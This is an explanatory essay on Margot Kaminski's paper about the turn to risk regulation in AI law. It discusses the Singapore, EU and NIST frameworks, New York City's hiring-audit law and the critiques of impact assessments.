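# Margot Kaminski's "The Developing Law of AI: A Turn to Risk Regulation"

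## What the paper argues and what it means by risk regulation

*The Developing Law of AI* is a 26-page paper by Margot Kaminski, an American law professor who works on privacy, free expression and the law of new technologies. Lawfare, an online outlet covering law and national security, published it in April 2023. Kaminski argues that lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Singapore are settling on one way of governing artificial intelligence, which she calls risk regulation. They ask organisations to find and reduce the risks of their systems, and then let the systems run. In her view, lawmakers have picked a weak form of risk regulation and seldom admit the drawbacks of that choice.

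Kaminski was an associate professor at the University of Colorado when the paper came out. She has since become the school's Moses Lasky Professor of Law and, according to Colorado Law's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law* (2025), has served on the state's AI Act task force. The paper is part of a series that Rozenshtein and Wittes launched in *The Digital Social Contract* (2020) to commission long papers on how technology and the companies behind it were changing the way societies govern themselves. Facebook funded the series at first. By 2023 the funders were the Knight Foundation and Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to a note in the paper, they chose neither topics nor authors and had no editorial role. Meta builds AI systems, so it has a stake in the laws Kaminski discusses, but she concludes that those laws should be tougher, which a company in its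 position is unlikely to want.

Kaminski covers much of the same ground in a longer article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, which she posted as a draft in August 2022 and which runs to 65 pages in the Boston University Law Review for 2023. That article is mainly a diagnosis, in which she compares five laws and proposals, including the EU's data protection regulation, and traces where their ideas of risk come from. In the Lawfare paper, which she wrote for policymakers, she trims the theory, adds Singapore's framework and devotes about a quarter of the pages to remedies.

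### From replacing people to managing risk

Early writing on AI and the law was mostly about machines replacing people, which legal scholars called the substitution effect. Scholars asked who pays when a self-driving car hits somebody, who answers for a bad treatment that software recommended, and what happens to justice if a program replaces a judge. They then turned to what people do better than machines, how to divide responsibility, and whether an AI system might count as a legal person.

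Regulators took a different approach, and a car crash that Kaminski examines in the longer article illustrates the difference. On a clear night in March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car's first warning to its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, came 0.2 seconds before impact. Lawyers usually begin by asking who did wrong. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a video at the time of the crash, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

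Looking at the same death as a matter of risk means starting months earlier. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The lone operators got bored on long shifts and looked at their phones. People are known to trust automation too much when it mostly works. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking. When Volvo tested the scenario with the braking left on, the car avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. Five days before Herzberg died, an operations manager emailed Uber executives urging them to bring back the second operator and shrink the fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause but also faulted Uber for an "inadequate safety culture". Investigators of this kind aim to make another crash less likely in every such car, and they have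 little to say about what Uber owes the family.

### What counts as risk regulation

Kaminski finds this second way of thinking throughout the new AI laws. Risk regulation, as she uses the term, measures and reduces a technology's risks and accepts those that remain in exchange for its benefits. Regulators apply it before harm happens, or at least while the technology is still spreading. They count benefits and harms across society, whereas a court would deal with one person's injury. An expert agency usually handles oversight. Lawmakers who choose this approach have already decided, knowingly or not, that people will use the technology.

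Most of her argument depends on that last feature. People try to avoid dangers, but they take risks for the sake of some benefit. Formal risk analysis also involves accepting some harm. The analyst multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the harm it would do, then weighs the result against the expected benefits. Crashes involving human drivers kill more than 38,000 Americans a year. If self-driving cars cut that to 19,000, they would count as a great success by this measure, perhaps rightly. But some of the 19,000 would be people whom no human driver would have hit, and whoever approved the cars on these grounds would have agreed to their deaths in advance. Kaminski doesn't say that this is always wrong. She wants lawmakers to recognise that it is a moral choice, which the word "risk" makes easy to overlook.

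Arizona could instead have banned Uber's cars, which would have protected Herzberg but given up whatever lives the technology may one day save. A ban is the strictest kind of precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. Licensing is more common, and would have required Uber to show a regulator that its cars were safe enough before driving them on public streets. American law uses precautionary regulation much more than its reputation suggests. The Delaney Clause of 1958 in effect banned food additives that research linked to cancer, and drug companies still have to show the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

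Tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured, applies after the crash, when the family sues. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful, but the legal process starts only when somebody is hurt and goes to a lawyer. Under risk regulation as Kaminski describes it, the state would have let the cars onto the road and required Uber to work out what could go wrong, test for it, take sensible precautions and keep records. That process would give Herzberg's family nothing, though it might protect later pedestrians without their knowing it.

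These categories overlap, and Kaminski's use of the term "risk regulation" varies. Sometimes she contrasts it with bans and lawsuits, as above. Elsewhere she uses it for a range of laws from strict licensing to voluntary self-policing, which includes drug approval. Her longer article sorts the tools of this broader kind of risk regulation into precautionary measures, the assessment and reduction of risks, and measures that apply once a product is in use. She thinks good risk regulation should borrow from both precaution and liability, and she criticizes the drafters of AI laws for adopting the tools for assessing and reducing risks but leaving out most of the others. She doesn't oppose risk regulation as such, though a reader who misses the shift in meaning could easily think she does.

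### Why it seemed to suit AI

The Tempe crash is a weak example of why to choose risk regulation over lawsuits, because there was an obvious victim and a physical injury, and the company settled. Many of the harms that worry AI regulators are very different. Another of Kaminski's cases is an algorithm that large American health systems and insurers used to select patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that it measured medical need by the cost of a patient's past care. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. The error cut the number of Black patients the algorithm selected by more than half.

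A patient whom the software passed over would probably have struggled to sue. Most would never have known. One who found out would have had to show that the algorithm caused the loss, rather than the doctor, the hospital or a long history of unequal treatment. The harm might also be an illness that appears years later and that extra care would have caught, and American courts are wary of injuries that have not happened yet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not give a person standing to claim damages in federal court. Lawyers and technical experts are also expensive, and each patient's loss may be small or uncertain, so no single patient has much reason to sue, even if their combined loss is enormous. A regulator who makes the developer check the design beforehand avoids nearly all of these problems, because one corrected design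 helps every patient.

Two months before Kaminski's paper appeared, Coglianese (2023), in *AI Safety and Accountability*, also described "risk-based" rules as a prevailing trend. Coglianese divided the law's options into liability after harm and regulation before it.

Lawmakers already had a model in environmental law. Legal scholars had been writing for years about "privacy pollution" and "data pollution", and the comparison describes well how the harm spreads. Somebody who lives downwind of a dozen factories can seldom prove which chimney made them ill. The illness may take decades to show, and no single neighbour has enough at stake to fight the case for everyone. Legislators responded partly with rules that apply early and to whole projects. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires officials to study a project's likely effects and publish their findings before work begins.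 According to Kaminski, AI policymakers adopted this practice of assessing first. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because there is no agreed way to test a hiring program for fairness as an inspector can test a river for a chemical. This difficulty accounts for much of what she calls "policy baggage", the known problems that risk regulation brings with it from other fields.

### The impact assessment

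The impact assessment is by far the most common instrument that drafters borrowed for the AI laws Kaminski studied. In an impact assessment, an organisation identifies, documents and often reduces a system's risks, usually before release. If Arizona had required Uber to do one, the company would have written down how a test drive could go wrong (for example, the sensors could miss a pedestrian at night, or the operator could stop watching the road), judged how likely and how serious each failure was, and decided what to do about it. Keeping two people in the car and leaving Volvo's brakes switched on would have been obvious precautions to include.

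Some laws require a company to assess a system once, before release, while others require it to repeat the assessment for as long as the system runs. A single assessment of Uber's programme in early 2017 would have described cars with two operators. Nobody would have had to review it, even though it would have been out of date by the winter.

Impact assessments also have mixed origins, in environmental, data protection and human rights law, and their purpose varies with the origin. NEPA's drafters wanted the public to read the assessment and argue about it. In European data protection law, it works more like a weaker form of licensing, in which the company examines itself and answers to a regulator, who may or may not check. Corporations use assessments for enterprise risk management, their continuing internal process for finding and reducing risks, including risks to themselves, and may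 never publish the results. Kaminski thinks these differences explain a recurring dispute in AI policy. Outside groups ask for impact assessments with NEPA in mind, and lawmakers give them something closer to the corporate kind.

Supporters say that a well-run assessment makes organisations reduce risks they would otherwise have ignored and think harder about what they value. They say it sometimes also lets the public hold organisations to account, or helps policymakers learn about a technology while the rules are still new. Critics reply that in practice it can be a box-ticking exercise. The Tempe case gives the critics some support. Uber's executives had a written warning about lone operators five days before the crash, so another internal document might well have changed nothing. An assessment sent to somebody with the power to stop the tests would probably have had a much better chance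 of making a difference.

That power depends on whether the assessment rests on hard law, which is binding and carries penalties, or soft law, which consists of guidance and standards that nobody is legally required to follow. Kaminski cites a count of 634 soft-law programmes for AI before 2019. Two of the three frameworks she examines in detail, from Singapore and the US standards agency NIST, are soft law. The third, the EU AI Act, was still a draft in April 2023 but was going to be hard law. Soft law can still have some legal effect. For example, a company in Singapore can cite its use of the framework as evidence that it complies with the country's binding data privacy law.

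Kaminski summarises the new law of AI in a few instructions: developers should watch their data, assess impacts, reduce harms and "maybe disclose some things to someone". She argues that this is a light form of risk regulation, and that choosing it is a value judgment lawmakers should have to defend. She makes three criticisms. First, risk regulation has well-documented failings in other fields, such as a tendency to neglect whatever is hard to count, and AI law is now inheriting them. Second, lawmakers chose a thin version that omits tools routinely used by regulators of drugs or toxic chemicals and gives injured people no new right to sue. Third, it assumes that any AI system will be acceptable once somebody has repaired it, an attitude she calls "techno-correctionism", borrowing the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term. She thinks some systems would do harm even if they worked perfectly,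 and that an impact assessment is a poor way to discover this.

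## How the three AI frameworks in the paper work

Kaminski finds that Singapore's framework, the draft EU AI Act and the NIST framework all combine data checks, impact assessment, harm reduction and some disclosure. Data checks come first because, according to Kaminski, drafters typically had in mind the familiar problem of software learning from bad data and giving bad results. Her example is the finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that facial recognition systems trained on white men's faces were notably bad at identifying Black women. Disclosure is the most loosely defined element and can mean explaining a decision to the person affected, publishing the assessment, sending it to a regulator or letting an outside auditor in.

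A hypothetical case helps show how much room this leaves. A retail chain buys software that ranks job applicants, which the vendor trained on records of shops' past hires and their managers' ratings of them. Recruiters read the top 50 applications and reject the rest unread. If those managers favoured men, the software may well do the same, and a woman ranked 300th will never learn why she was rejected.

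### Singapore: the company scores its own risks

Singapore released a first draft of its Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, and a second a year later. The framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it. Its two guiding principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should extend people's abilities and protect their interests. Its practical advice covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, how to run the system, and communication with the people it affects.

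Most of the advice on risk comes under internal governance. A company that already tracks its business risks can add AI to the same process. The retail chain would document where the vendor's hiring records came from and look for bias in whose records the vendor included and in how managers had measured good work. The vendor should train and test the software on different data, and could design it to report a confidence level for each ranking. The chain would write all this up in an impact assessment, review it from time to time, and have a plan in case its precautions failed.

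The framework also calls for more human involvement in a decision as the risk rises, and it too defines risk as severity multiplied by probability. The result depends heavily on who scores the severity and probability, as a small example with invented scores from 1 to 5 shows.

The chain's managers think the software is quite likely to rank a good applicant too low, so they give that error a probability of 4. They give it a severity of only 1, because the chain has hundreds of other applicants, and the resulting risk is 4. They think the software is less likely to rank a bad applicant near the top, so they give that error a probability of 2. But after a bad hire the chain would lose wages and have to search again, so they give it a severity of 4, for a risk of 8. On these scores, the recruiters should spend their time double-checking the top of the list.

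If the woman in 300th place set the severity scores, being wrongly passed over would be a 5 and the chain's bad hire a 1. With the same probabilities, the risks would be 20 and 2, and the recruiters should read the rejected applications instead. A conscientious company might score the harm from her point of view, which would fit the principle of protecting people's interests. But under Singapore's framework the company does the scoring, and no regulator checks the result.

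### The EU: binding duties and two ways to meet them

The European Commission's April 2021 draft AI Act sorted uses of AI into three tiers. It would have banned a few uses as unacceptably risky, including social scoring by public authorities, real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, and systems that influence people subliminally in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. High-risk uses would have carried heavy duties. For all other uses, the draft encouraged companies to adopt similar practices voluntarily. It would also have let regulators impose large penalties.

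Recruitment software was on the high-risk list. Most of the duties would have fallen on the vendor, as the system's provider, and few on the retail chain. The vendor would have had to meet requirements on data quality and accuracy, keep records, register the system and run a "risk management system". That meant identifying the risks, testing the software before sale, taking suitable precautions and checking for harm after release (post-market monitoring). The draft differs most clearly from Singapore's approach in providing for government oversight after release. It was vaguer about what would satisfy its requirements, leaving much of the substance to standards bodies, the Commission and even the companies themselves.

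Before selling the software, the vendor would also have needed a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Kaminski treats this as the Act's version of the impact assessment. If AI was a safety component of a product already subject to such checks, such as the controls of a lift, an independent organisation known as a notified body would have had to approve it. Providers of systems that mainly threatened fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, would have checked and certified their own work. This group included the hiring software. The exception was remote biometric identification, which would have needed outside review.

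Kaminski calls this strange, and it does seem backwards if discrimination is as serious as a faulty lift. The Commission's reasons were mostly practical. Product safety law already had outside assessors and procedures, and the Commission wanted AI components to go through the same process as the products they were part of. Hiring software and other stand-alone systems needed a new scheme. For these, the Commission argued that thorough internal checks, backed by strong enforcement later, "could be an effective and reasonable solution" at such an early stage of regulation. These reasons explain the split, but they are no reason to think that companies judge their own effects on rights any better than their effects on safety. The approach also depends on enforcement after the software is in use, when the woman in 300th place has already lost the job.

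The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with two additions that give more weight to rights. Article 27 requires some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the ranking software would have to complete an assessment, but an ordinary retail chain would not.

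Article 86 would be more useful to the rejected applicant. When an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The draft did not include this right. She could learn that her ranking counted for more than anything else in her application, but Article 86 would not require the chain to reconsider her or pay her anything.

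The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them during 2026. The vendor of the ranking software therefore does not have to meet them yet, and nobody yet knows whether self-certification works.

### NIST: four functions and no enforcement

In 2020 Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. Its core is about ten pages long, compared with about seventy for the draft EU Act. Nobody enforces the NIST framework, but Kaminski expects it to influence how industry behaves.

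She describes it as a cycle of three functions, called map, measure and manage. The retail chain would first map its risks by finding and describing what could go wrong with the ranking and for whom. It would then measure them, with numbers where possible, for example by comparing how often men and women reach the top 50. Finally, it would manage them, which can include considering an alternative that doesn't use AI, or switching the system off. These options are more sceptical of AI than one might expect in guidance for companies that want to use it, though the chain alone would decide whether to take them.

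Version 1.0 of the NIST framework has a fourth function, "govern", which runs through the other three. It covers who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks and whether its people take them seriously. Kaminski leaves it out of her list, but she discusses much of its content, including NIST's emphasis on "a culture of risk management" in which staff can challenge a risky design. The omission doesn't weaken her argument, because she thinks the framework is mainly about enterprise risk management, and "govern" is the function that deals most directly with how a company runs itself.

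### What happened when New York City required audits

When Kaminski wrote, none of the three frameworks had yet required any company to do anything, so there was no record of compliance to examine. Such a record now exists for a New York City law that she mentions only in a footnote. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, covers software that makes or "substantially" assists hiring or promotion decisions. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

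The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the software. The law therefore includes the assessment and disclosure parts of Kaminski's recipe but leaves out the duty to reduce harm.

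Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe how, in the autumn of 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as if looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

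The study can't show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, so two companies with identical software could truthfully give different answers, and an outsider has no way to check either. Some of the 391 employers may also have used no such software, or sent their notices only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell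 graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule, which makes it less likely that the good results reflect fair software. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That decision may have been sensible, because publishing a bad ratio gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence of discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. Employers who face this risk will tend to publish audits mainly when the results are favorable.

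Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, later gathered all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Their results were less favourable, with 53 per cent of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between the two studies' results is smaller than it looks, because a single audit contains many ratios and is counted if just one of them is low. But the later study also found reasons why even a good ratio may mean little. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function.

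Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 50 people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to about 0.53. If all 50 were women it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. On the worst assumption, which they admit is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that some vendors present as proof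 of fairness. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

The law has changed how some employers behave. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes New York employers that gave up such tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company in the Cornell survey kept its software but stopped using it for jobs in the city. Whether this helps applicants depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters.

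The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and according to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the quality of the data.

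The department's commissioner at the time had given its own explanation to the City Council that summer. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department was no expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. Mayuga also reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints proves little, because applicants seldom know that software ranked them, and most who phoned the city would apparently have reached the wrong office.

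Timko and Schmidt describe the department's reply to the Comptroller in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and did the audits for about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully. It declined to find out why so few people complain or to set up a process for detecting violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had found, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

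Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's warning to its clients that November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Unlike the Cornell students, a commissioner with subpoena power could demand to see how an employer uses its software and so test the claim that the law does not apply.

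## Why Kaminski thinks risk regulation falls short, and the replies

New York's hiring law was loosely drafted, and the department responsible for it got no extra money for the job. Kaminski thinks fixing both would solve only part of the problem, because risk regulation brings policy baggage from other fields. Her examples come mostly from chemicals, food and nuclear power.

### Harms that are hard to count

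Suppose a police force wants facial recognition on its street cameras, and the law requires it to measure and reduce the risks. The force can measure how often the software mistakes one person for another, and whether it does so more often with Black women than with white men. If the error rates are bad, the force can buy better software. It has no similar measure of how life in a city changes when the police can look up where anybody has been. Kaminski expects such an agency to work on the error rate and neglect the surveillance. Better software could even make things worse, because police will find more uses for cameras that identify everyone correctly.

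Privacy law has the same difficulty because nobody can count losses of dignity or autonomy the way an investigator can count cases of identity theft. The draft EU AI Act called for testing against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and in her longer article Kaminski questions how a company would do that for dignity.

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor whom Kaminski cites for the opposing view, argues in *Beyond Data* (2022) that risk methods can and should protect human rights. A risk assessment doesn't have to use numbers to do this. For example, an assessor could write that constant face-tracking would probably keep some people away from protests, call that a severe interference with freedom of assembly, and advise the police not to buy the system. Kaminski accepts that human rights assessments suit AI's contested harms in some ways, but says they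 run into similar problems.

Mantelero seems right that an assessment can describe a harm it can't measure, but the description's influence depends on who reads it. A police chief weighing a paragraph about protests against a projected fall in burglaries will probably choose the fall in burglaries, unless the law treats some interferences with rights as unacceptable whatever the benefit.

### Unknown risks counted as zero

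In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can quantify the likelihood of harm, from uncertainty, where one can't. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, argues that American regulators have good techniques for risk but tend to ignore uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify their probability.

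Kaminski borrows another of Farber's nuclear cases. In a 1979 rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, the Commission assumed that solid waste, once buried, would never escape, though it knew this was uncertain. In Farber's account, the agency felt optimistic and "decided simply to ignore the problem". The rock at the containment site turned out to have fractures that let through water, which can carry plutonium.

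The case is a little less damning than it sounds. The United States has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants, so no such waste has leaked from one, and the mistake was in a forecast. When the Supreme Court upheld the assumption in 1983, it noted that the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and had been cautious in some of its other estimates. But officials who licensed individual power plants then had to use the estimate of zero, which gave nobody a reason to re-examine the risk.

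Kaminski thinks the same mistake is easy to make with AI, because an AI system and the people around it form a complex system, which has many small failures and a few enormous ones. Farber illustrates the difficulty with a microphone already picking up some feedback from the loudspeakers. Turning the volume down slightly makes little difference, but turning it up slightly may produce a shriek. An error in the estimate therefore matters mainly if things are worse than expected, and past data rarely include the worst events.

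With Farber's remedy, regulators might avoid this mistake without giving up risk regulation. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say which is more likely to be right. Farber would have the decision-maker choose a weight, α, between 0 and 1 for the worst plausible case and give the remaining weight to the best. Leaving aside refinements for risk aversion, an α of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or $5.5 billion, and a more pessimistic α of 0.9 gives $9.1 billion, so neither counts the harm as zero. The choice of α still depends on temperament, but an official has to make it openly.

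In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt makes a related complaint about larger dangers. "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that hardly anyone predicts. Kolt agrees that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or hard to quantify. But Kaminski writes mostly about discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions, and Kolt thinks such problems already receive far more resources than threats to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions. Kolt wants regulators to try several unrelated approaches at once, keep testing new ones, and give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

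This extends Kaminski's argument more than it rebuts it, though it changes the priorities. She puts much of her hope in lawsuits and individual rights, but a right to appeal a decision is little use when a failure hits a whole country at once.

### Value choices that look technical

Regulators often have only animal studies to go on when deciding how much of a chemical people can safely eat. They settled on a factor of 100 to convert the animal results into a limit for humans. That number came largely from a judgment about how careful to be, though it looks scientific. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) used the term "science charade" for cases where experts make policy decisions in the guise of technical ones. Outsiders can rarely tell where the science stops, and agencies may delay for years while they look for a scientific answer to a question about values.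 In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), who represented the chemical industry as a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation.

Courts can encourage the habit by insisting that agencies quantify risks. Winters (2013) argues in *False Certainty* that the resulting numbers look objective but leave plenty of room for political manoeuvring.

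Kaminski sees this problem in arguments about AI fairness, where people debate formulas and only later notice that they disagree about values. For example, suppose a hypothetical tool predicts who will commit another crime, and it assesses 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Others the tool flags wrongly | 10 | 4 |
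| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The developer can truthfully say that, in both groups, the tool is equally good at catching reoffenders and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend. But a man in group A who would never have reoffended could correctly point out that he was four times as likely to be flagged as a similar man in group B.

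Better programming won't remove the disagreement. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is the product of three numbers: the share of reoffenders caught, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, and the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders. For group A that is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%. Only the last number differs, and it depends on the groups, not the tool. If the developer loosened the tool's standards for group B until it wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders there too, it would flag 16 people wrongly and 16 correctly, so only half its flags in group B would be right. All three percentages can match only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

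Mathematics shows that somebody has to choose between the equalities, but it can't determine which one matters. That depends partly on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a judge keeps them in jail, a wrong flag is terrible, and the 20% and 5% look like the figures to worry about. If a flag only leads to an offer of job training, the people the tool misses may have the stronger complaint. A law that only requires "fairness" leaves this choice to the company's engineers, who may not realise they are making it.

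But the table also supports measurement. Judges who rely on instinct may treat the two groups just as unequally, and nobody would have the figures to show it. The charade Wagner describes depends on experts hiding the choice, and publishing all three percentages would make that much harder.

### Four kinds of risk regulation

Kaminski's second criticism is that lawmakers have chosen a kind of risk regulation that will disappoint many who asked for regulation. Her longer article describes four models of risk regulation that would treat the police cameras quite differently.

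American agencies developed a heavily quantitative model of risk regulation between the 1960s and the 1980s. An official using it would estimate how many crimes the cameras would solve and how many wrongful arrests they would cause, put a value on each, and approve the cameras if the benefits were larger. Under NEPA, the environmental law, risk assessment serves as democratic oversight. Under that model, the police would publish an assessment before installing the cameras, and residents could read it and object.

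In Britain, the Hampton Report of 2005 recommended that regulators focus on the greatest risks. A national regulator following it would rate each police force as high, medium or low risk and inspect the high-risk forces most often. Kaminski thinks the EU AI Act, with its risk tiers, clearly derives from this approach. Under enterprise risk management, the last model, the police force would manage the cameras' risks internally, along with its own risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

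A law can combine these models, but their aims conflict, and the Lawfare paper focuses on the conflict between enterprise risk management and NEPA. An organisation that manages its own risks has most reason to care about harm to the public when that harm might lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal. Surveillance that residents never find out about may lead to none of these. Residents would at least learn about the surveillance from a published assessment.

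Defenders of the corporate model say that companies will search less honestly for problems if they have to publish what they find, and that rivals may learn their secrets. The New York employers that paid for bias audits and then kept them private lend this some support. Public consultation is also expensive, and a city can't hold hearings as often as a company can check its software, which can be every month.

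Kaminski acknowledges that NEPA has its own weaknesses. It requires officials to take a "hard look" at a project's effects, but they may then go ahead with the project whatever they find. Farber, in *Confronting Uncertainty under NEPA*, adds that this duty has been difficult to turn into workable rules for catastrophic risks, which are unlikely but extreme. Consultation can also overburden the communities that AI systems are most likely to harm, because so many groups want to consult them.

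Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass, companies would have kept their full assessments private, while the Federal Trade Commission would have published an annual report and a database of extracts. This compromise addresses the worry about honesty fairly well and suggests that the two models are easier to combine than the Lawfare paper implies. But it doesn't resolve who decides when a company thinks a risk is worth taking and the public disagrees.

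Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more patient with weak assessments. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst argues that assessments have two purposes, to make companies think about harm early and to leave a record from which lawmakers can learn. Even if companies do the thinking badly for years, the record can still be useful. This is roughly what happened in New York, where researchers learned a great deal from the few audits that employers published. However, a company that follows the NIST framework can keep its record private, which prevents lawmakers from learning from it. Kaminski also replies that regulation may never move beyond this first step. Many organisations have already built their compliance work around the assessments that EU data protection law requires, and such habits are hard to change.

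Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares Kaminski's fear that early rules will become hard to change and that industry will capture them, but concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI alone. Dickinson argues that courts can adapt the general law of fraud, injury and contract to new technology case by case, as they have before. Kaminski also wants courts to do more. But general law did very little for the patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over, and Dickinson's argument is weakest for hidden, widespread harms like theirs.

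### Fixing a system or refusing it

Kaminski's third criticism would stand even if regulators could measure every harm and published all the results. It extends to regulators Jessica Eaglin's complaint about a habit of legal scholars, which Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". In *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame* (2021), Eaglin argues that sentencing software makes sense only in a society that race has already shaped. Eaglin complains that scholars ask whether the tools are transparent, whether they treat groups equally and how to get judges to follow them, but pay much less attention to how the law helped to create mass imprisonment, the problem that these tools are supposed to solve.

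Kaminski's main examples are systems that work. Even if facial recognition is accurate, there is still the question of whether the police should be able to follow everybody. She cites a 2022 ruling in which a judge declared Buenos Aires' system for finding fugitives unconstitutional. Accurate sentencing software would change the purpose of a sentence. A judge who gives a longer term because people with similar records often reoffend is punishing the defendant partly for what others did. Some people will accept that for the sake of public safety and others won't, and a more accurate score wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

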